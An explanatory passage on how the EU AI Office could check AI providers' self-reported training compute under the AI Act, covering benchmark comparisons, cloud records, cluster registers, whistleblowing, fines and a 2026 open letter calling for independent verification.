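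Erben and colleagues suggest treating a difference of more than tenfold between estimates as evidence of non-compliance. This is far too lenient near the threshold, where a provider needs to understate its figure by only a factor of two to stay below it. But honest estimates can also differ by a factor of two, so a discrepancy smaller than tenfold should lead to questions rather than a fine. The provider also supplies all the figures, so it could falsify them consistently.

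#### Comparing compute with performance

Benchmark scores offer a check that does not depend on the provider's records. More compute usually produces better scores, so the authority can estimate a model's compute from its scores. Erben and colleagues propose investigating models that score unusually well for their reported compute.

A high score cannot prove that a report is false, because developers differ so much in efficiency that this check would often flag honest companies that are good at training. The flagged models would still be worth examining, since the Commission may need to designate a very capable model below the threshold whether or not its provider lied.

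#### Cloud records and registers of clusters

The records that cloud companies keep for billing and performance monitoring show how many chips a customer had, how fast the chips were connected, and how long the customer used them. Thousands of closely connected chips running for weeks suggest a large training run. The records give only an upper limit on the computation used for training, since the chips may have done other work. Each cloud company also sees only its own part of a customer's activity. The records are less independent when the cloud company and the model developer belong to the same group, as at Google.

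Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission obtain these records from cloud companies. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so even with a new law the EU would need help from other governments. They suggest that, as a first step, providers voluntarily ask their cloud companies for records that support their reported totals. The AI Office could encourage this by asking those providers fewer follow-up questions.

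To find undeclared training runs, the EU could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must do to prevent money laundering. The American executive order instructed the government to require such checks for foreign customers training powerful models. It also required companies to report clusters with a theoretical speed above 10^20 FLOP per second.

That limit would be too high for an EU register. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that speed reaches the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in less than three days. A cluster one tenth as fast would reach it in 29 days but would not be on the register. Including every cluster that could reach the threshold in six months would require a limit of about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or roughly 1,600 H100 chips. Many clusters on such a register would never train a large model, so the authority could use it only to decide where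 to make enquiries.

The AI Office can already build a partial register from public sources, since companies often announce their purchases. Meta, for example, announced that it was buying 350,000 H100s. Satellite images and energy data could reveal others, but Erben and colleagues would keep such intrusive monitoring for companies suspected of persistent fraud. Chips that securely log their own work would provide better evidence than any of these sources, but the technology is not ready.

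#### Whistleblowers and fines

An employee may know that a total is false even when every document is consistent with it. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's whistleblower directive protects people from retaliation when they report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues want secure, anonymous reporting channels for staff at AI developers and cloud companies. Whistleblowing is probably the best available way to find deliberate fraud, because it does not depend on records that the provider controls. It may work less well for employees in California or China, where the directive gives them little practical protection against their employer.

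The Commission's power to evaluate models is less useful for detecting avoidance, because an evaluation shows what a model can do but not how many operations were used to train it. Fines can deter avoidance even when the chance of detection is small. For a company with EUR 10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is EUR 300 million. If hiding a model saves the company EUR 10 million in compliance costs, a one-in-thirty chance of paying the maximum cancels the gain. In practice the chance must be higher, because the Commission will rarely impose the maximum.

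### The call for independent checks

The Commission's ability to use these powers is in dispute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission faced criticism in October 2026 over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter to the European Council. Members of the European Parliament Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper joined them, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

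As Uuk summarises it, the letter argues that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. It calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, including those about compute and evaluation results. It also calls on the Commission to follow up its requests for information with every step the Act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

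To check evaluation results, the AI Office mainly needs skilled staff and computing power, as well as access to the model, which it can already demand. More staff would also help it cross-check compute figures, but it cannot independently confirm a total without records from cloud companies, most of whose data centres are outside the EU. The letter also asks the EU to support a Technology Stability Board for AI, an international body that Canada has proposed. This body could usefully work on an agreement to share cloud records, since the EU cannot obtain most of them alone.
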